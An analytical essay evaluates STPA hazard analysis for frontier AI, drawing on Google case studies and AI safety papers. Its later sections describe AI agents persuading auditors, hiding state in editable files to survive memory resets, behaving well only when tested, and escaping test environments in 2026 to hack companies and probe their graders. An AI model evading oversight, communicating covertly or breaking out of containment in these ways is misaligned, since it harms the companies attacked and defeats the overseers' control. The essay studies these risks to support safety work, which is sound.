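In a pilot Google published in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in Google's services. An STPA done up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to a passage Mylius quotes. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, which sounds like little effort. But the people who made the judgement about prevention already knew what had gone wrong, and John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the account. Thomas also wrote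 a 2024 evaluation of STPA for aviation safety, so that evaluation isn't independent evidence either.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) gives an example of the kind of flaw STPA finds. Google runs a program that cuts a service's quota (its allowance of computing resources) if the service keeps using less than it has. Cutting the quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. The engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood less well how the program got its usage figures.

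In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota to match. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no notice that the cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. It is unclear from the article whether the STPA came before or after the outage.

An example from Google Maps is better evidence, because the engineers found the flaw before it did any harm. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a program that receives lists of closed roads from another organisation, compares each list with the previous one, and sends Google Maps only the differences. Suppose a new list adds 25th Street, but the command to close it on the map gets lost. The next list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no change and never resends the command. The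 program's process model is wrong because it assumes the map matches the last list.

The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would take on the order of months. Nobody knows whether ordinary testing would have caught it first.

Klein and colleagues also report that STPA found additional issues in past incidents. This is the closest Google comes to comparing STPA with another method, but they give no figures, and any second look might have found something. Google's usual practice was also its own mixture of data-flow diagrams, reliability targets and reviews after outages, so improving on it is little evidence that STPA beats FMEA or fault trees. That claim still rests mostly on Leveson and Thomas's own summary of the comparisons.

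None of the three main STPA studies on frontier AI includes a controlled comparison. Mylius had no second team for comparison. Barrett and colleagues say they did not contrast their framework with others and don't claim it is the best. Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA but set them aside on methodological grounds, without trying them on the same scenario.

### Cost and skill

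One objection is that STPA is too slow and requires too much paperwork for companies that release models every few months. The Google figures suggest that a limited analysis is feasible. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that the analyses together found hundreds of scenarios. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner analysed a programme that curates training material on generative AI. They met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 hours in total, and describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive".

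Mylius replies that a company can concentrate on the losses it cares about most. This reduces the work in the third step, where the analysts pursue only the unsafe control actions that lead to those losses, but they still have to draw a detailed control structure first. He also expects companies to reuse much of an analysis for other threat models and products.

Finding people with the skill to do STPA may be harder than finding the time for it. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and found that choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineers discuss adapting the "pure" method to make it practical for commercial software. An AI developer could do the same, but evidence about the full method would then apply less directly to the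 shortened one.

### Ranking without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so a company with hundreds of scenarios gets no automatic ranking. Carlucci and colleagues reply that for loss of control, the probabilities aren't available anyway. The usual quantitative approach splits a threat into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. Analysts have done this for AI-assisted cyberattacks, where they have a standard list of attack steps and decades of data. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are too immature to provide the estimates instead.

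This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but developers still have to choose which fixes to make first. Google's engineers place possible fixes on a grid of effort against impact and look for those with low effort and high impact. This lets them order the work without estimating a probability for each scenario, though anyone who rates a fix as "high impact" is probably making a rough guess about likelihood. A frontier developer could do the same and write the guess down, so that others can dispute it.

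Developers can also now measure how often smaller incidents happen, such as agents getting past a restriction in testing, though this rate is of little help in estimating the rate of catastrophes.

### Different analysts, different maps

Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They say this is normal for qualitative methods, which rely on analysts' judgements but make them open to checking.

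Their own work shows how much analyses can vary. Both they and Mylius studied an AI agent that works inside the company that built it, and both listed six losses, but Mylius listed 18 hazards and they listed eight. More importantly, they included the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, which they consider the most distinctive loss in this setting. Mylius listed only losses of intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and operating capacity. Since every later step traces back to a loss, a team that starts from his list could apply STPA correctly and still give little attention to the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most.

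The variation has a use, though. If two teams analyse the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If the teams find *a* and *b* scenarios and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If one team finds 40 types of scenario, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 47 between them, so about three remain. The formula assumes that a scenario found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice both teams will notice the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

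No method can promise to find everything. Barrett and colleagues say this of every hazard analysis technique they know, STPA included.

### Scenarios written by a language model

Language models could reduce the labour, since they can produce candidate scenarios faster than people can read them. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate roughly 250 loss scenarios, which they then merged into 35 types.

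More scenarios don't necessarily mean better coverage. A language model tends to repeat what people have already written, so it may produce a dozen versions of "the reviewer is overloaded" and miss a failure that nobody has described. Merging can make this worse, because an analyst may fold an odd scenario that appears once among 250 into a larger group and lose the detail that made it different. People who read the list may also overlook gaps, because editing 250 suggestions is easier than asking what is missing.

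As a simple precaution, analysts could write their own scenarios before they see the model's. They could also keep any scenarios that fit no group and review them separately. Mylius is optimistic about automation, but cites work by Graydon and Lehman that recommends treating machine-written safety arguments as experimental until research shows they are valid. If the model under analysis also writes the scenarios, it could leave one out to avoid the safeguard that scenario calls for.

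### An AI that works against its controllers

The objections so far would also apply to an aircraft or a chemical plant, but a more serious one is specific to capable AI. Unlike a faulty hydraulic valve, an AI agent might study the system that controls it and act unsafely when nobody is checking. It might also be better at finding gaps in the controls than the people who designed them.

STPA can represent an uncooperative agent. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. It can do so because its output reaches the auditor directly, the company never rotates auditors, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions. In another, a program resets the agent's memory between tasks, so the agent stores information for itself in small changes to files it is allowed to edit. Both scenarios lead to ordinary fixes, such as a second reviewer or tighter limits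 on which files the agent can access.

But a person had to think of each trick. The control structure shows the channels that analysts know about, and an adversary looks for one they missed. STPA's worst-case assumption doesn't solve this, because analysts can only assume the failure of safeguards they have included in the control structure.

Barrett and colleagues partly defend STPA by arguing that it already deals with organisations, and that people are also opaque and sometimes deceptive. A chief executive, for example, manages thousands of employees who together know and can do far more than any one person. They acknowledge that AI may differ in its speed, in how hard it pushes towards a goal, and in how widely it can deceive. The comparison also seems weak to me because employees have different interests and some report wrongdoing, whereas a thousand copies of one model may share the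 same flaw.

It helps to look at what control requires. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four conditions, which Leveson took from the cybernetician W. R. Ashby. Applied to staff overseeing an advanced AI, they are:

- **Goal.** The staff must know what limits they are trying to maintain.
- **Action.** They must be able to change what the AI does. This fails if it acts faster than they can respond.
- **Model.** They need a good enough understanding of how the AI behaves. Developers have only a partial one.
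- **Observability.** They must be able to find out what state the AI is in. This fails if it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

If one of these conditions can't be met, rearranging teams and monitors won't produce control. I read the best reply from Barrett and colleagues as making this point. They argue that modelling a system can help its designers see that it is uncontrollable and so should not be built, which would make STPA useful even for an AI more capable than its controllers.

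I think the reply works only when the diagram shows a missing condition, which is a strong reason to stop. A diagram in which every condition appears to hold is much weaker evidence for going ahead, since a deceptive AI would try to make the feedback look right. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, and say there can be no evidence on that yet.

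Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, goes further. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* argues that engineers who apply their methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the study of what it means, precisely, for something to have goals and make decisions.

In Long's account, safety assurance begins with drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Engineers miss risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. They then usually limit the safety claim to particular operating conditions and intended use.

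A general-purpose agent fits this procedure badly. It can write new programs and open connections to other services, so the boundary may move while the agent works. Its "intended use" covers almost anything a person does at a computer. STPA avoids part of the difficulty because it assumes worst-case surroundings and can cover deliberate attacks, but analysts still have to draw a boundary in the first step.

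The same scientific gap affects the evidence at the end of a safety case. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under pressure to continue, and to give companies a stamp of approval. OpenAI is more hopeful about safety cases but acknowledges that each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation-style rigour hard to reach.

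STPA can identify which safety claims need evidence, but it can't supply that evidence. For example, the analysis might show that a deployment is safe only if the agent isn't hiding its aims, and the company may have no test that supports that claim. Knowing this is useful if someone has the authority to act on it. Otherwise, the STPA diagram could become part of the stamp of approval that Westover fears.

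### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face and were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. According to Porcaro, the data they reached was fairly benign, just answers to a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had breached several other services.

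Investigators could examine these events with CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. Both methods use the same kind of control structure, which CAST investigators draw as it existed at the time of the accident. For each controller, they ask what it should have done, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had. They then look for causes that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or an unreviewed change. According to Mylius, investigators have used CAST on the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the Boeing 737 Max, and Google lists a CAST analysis of misnamed cities on Google Maps.

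CAST avoids picking one root cause. A conventional account of the Hugging Face attack might end with the weakness that let the agents out. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the testers thought the environment was closed, and why nobody found out sooner that it wasn't. The mapping in the table is illustrative and based on my own reading of published summaries. A real investigation would need the companies' logs and interviews with their staff.

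| Event | Possible flaw in the control loop | Question for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment | Process model: the testers believed that the test was isolated | What would have told them that this had stopped being true? |
| OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI | Feedback: the signal was missing, late or misread | Which signals existed, and who received them? |
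| Agents used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions | Control structure: the designers may not have known about this channel | How did they decide which channels to restrict? |

The first two flaws reinforce each other, because someone who is sure that a test is sealed has little reason to watch for traffic leaving it. In Google's quota outage, a dangerous state similarly lasted for weeks without anyone receiving a warning. Falzone and Treynor Sloss stress that a hazard can exist well before the accident, which gives engineers time to act. Here, the hazard began when the agents could reach the internet, before they attacked anyone. An automatic check that the environment is still closed would target that earlier point.

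The control loop is less useful for explaining why the agents attacked at all. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community largely sees the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They seek a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A CAST investigation could also examine the agents' training, but investigators would need to know what the agents had learned from it, which a diagram of commands and feedback can't show.

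The fit between the incidents and the table is also weak evidence for STPA, because almost any accident would fit somewhere. STAMP defines an accident as a failure of control, and Thomas's four classes of scenario cover every part of the control loop. Hindsight also removes the hardest part of the work. Before the event, someone would have had to pick "the test is not really isolated" out of hundreds of entries and pay for a fix.

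It is fairer to judge STPA by what analysts had written before July 2026. Mylius's hazards included an agent creating unauthorised connections to outside services, which is close to what happened. Carlucci and colleagues had warned about late detection and late intervention a month earlier. But Mylius explicitly excluded testing before deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent already in internal use. Both also defined losses from the developer's point of view, so harm to another company counted mainly through its effect on the developer. The agents broke out during tests, and the victims were other companies. A wider scope might have led the analysts to consider that combination, but STPA leaves the choice of scope to them.
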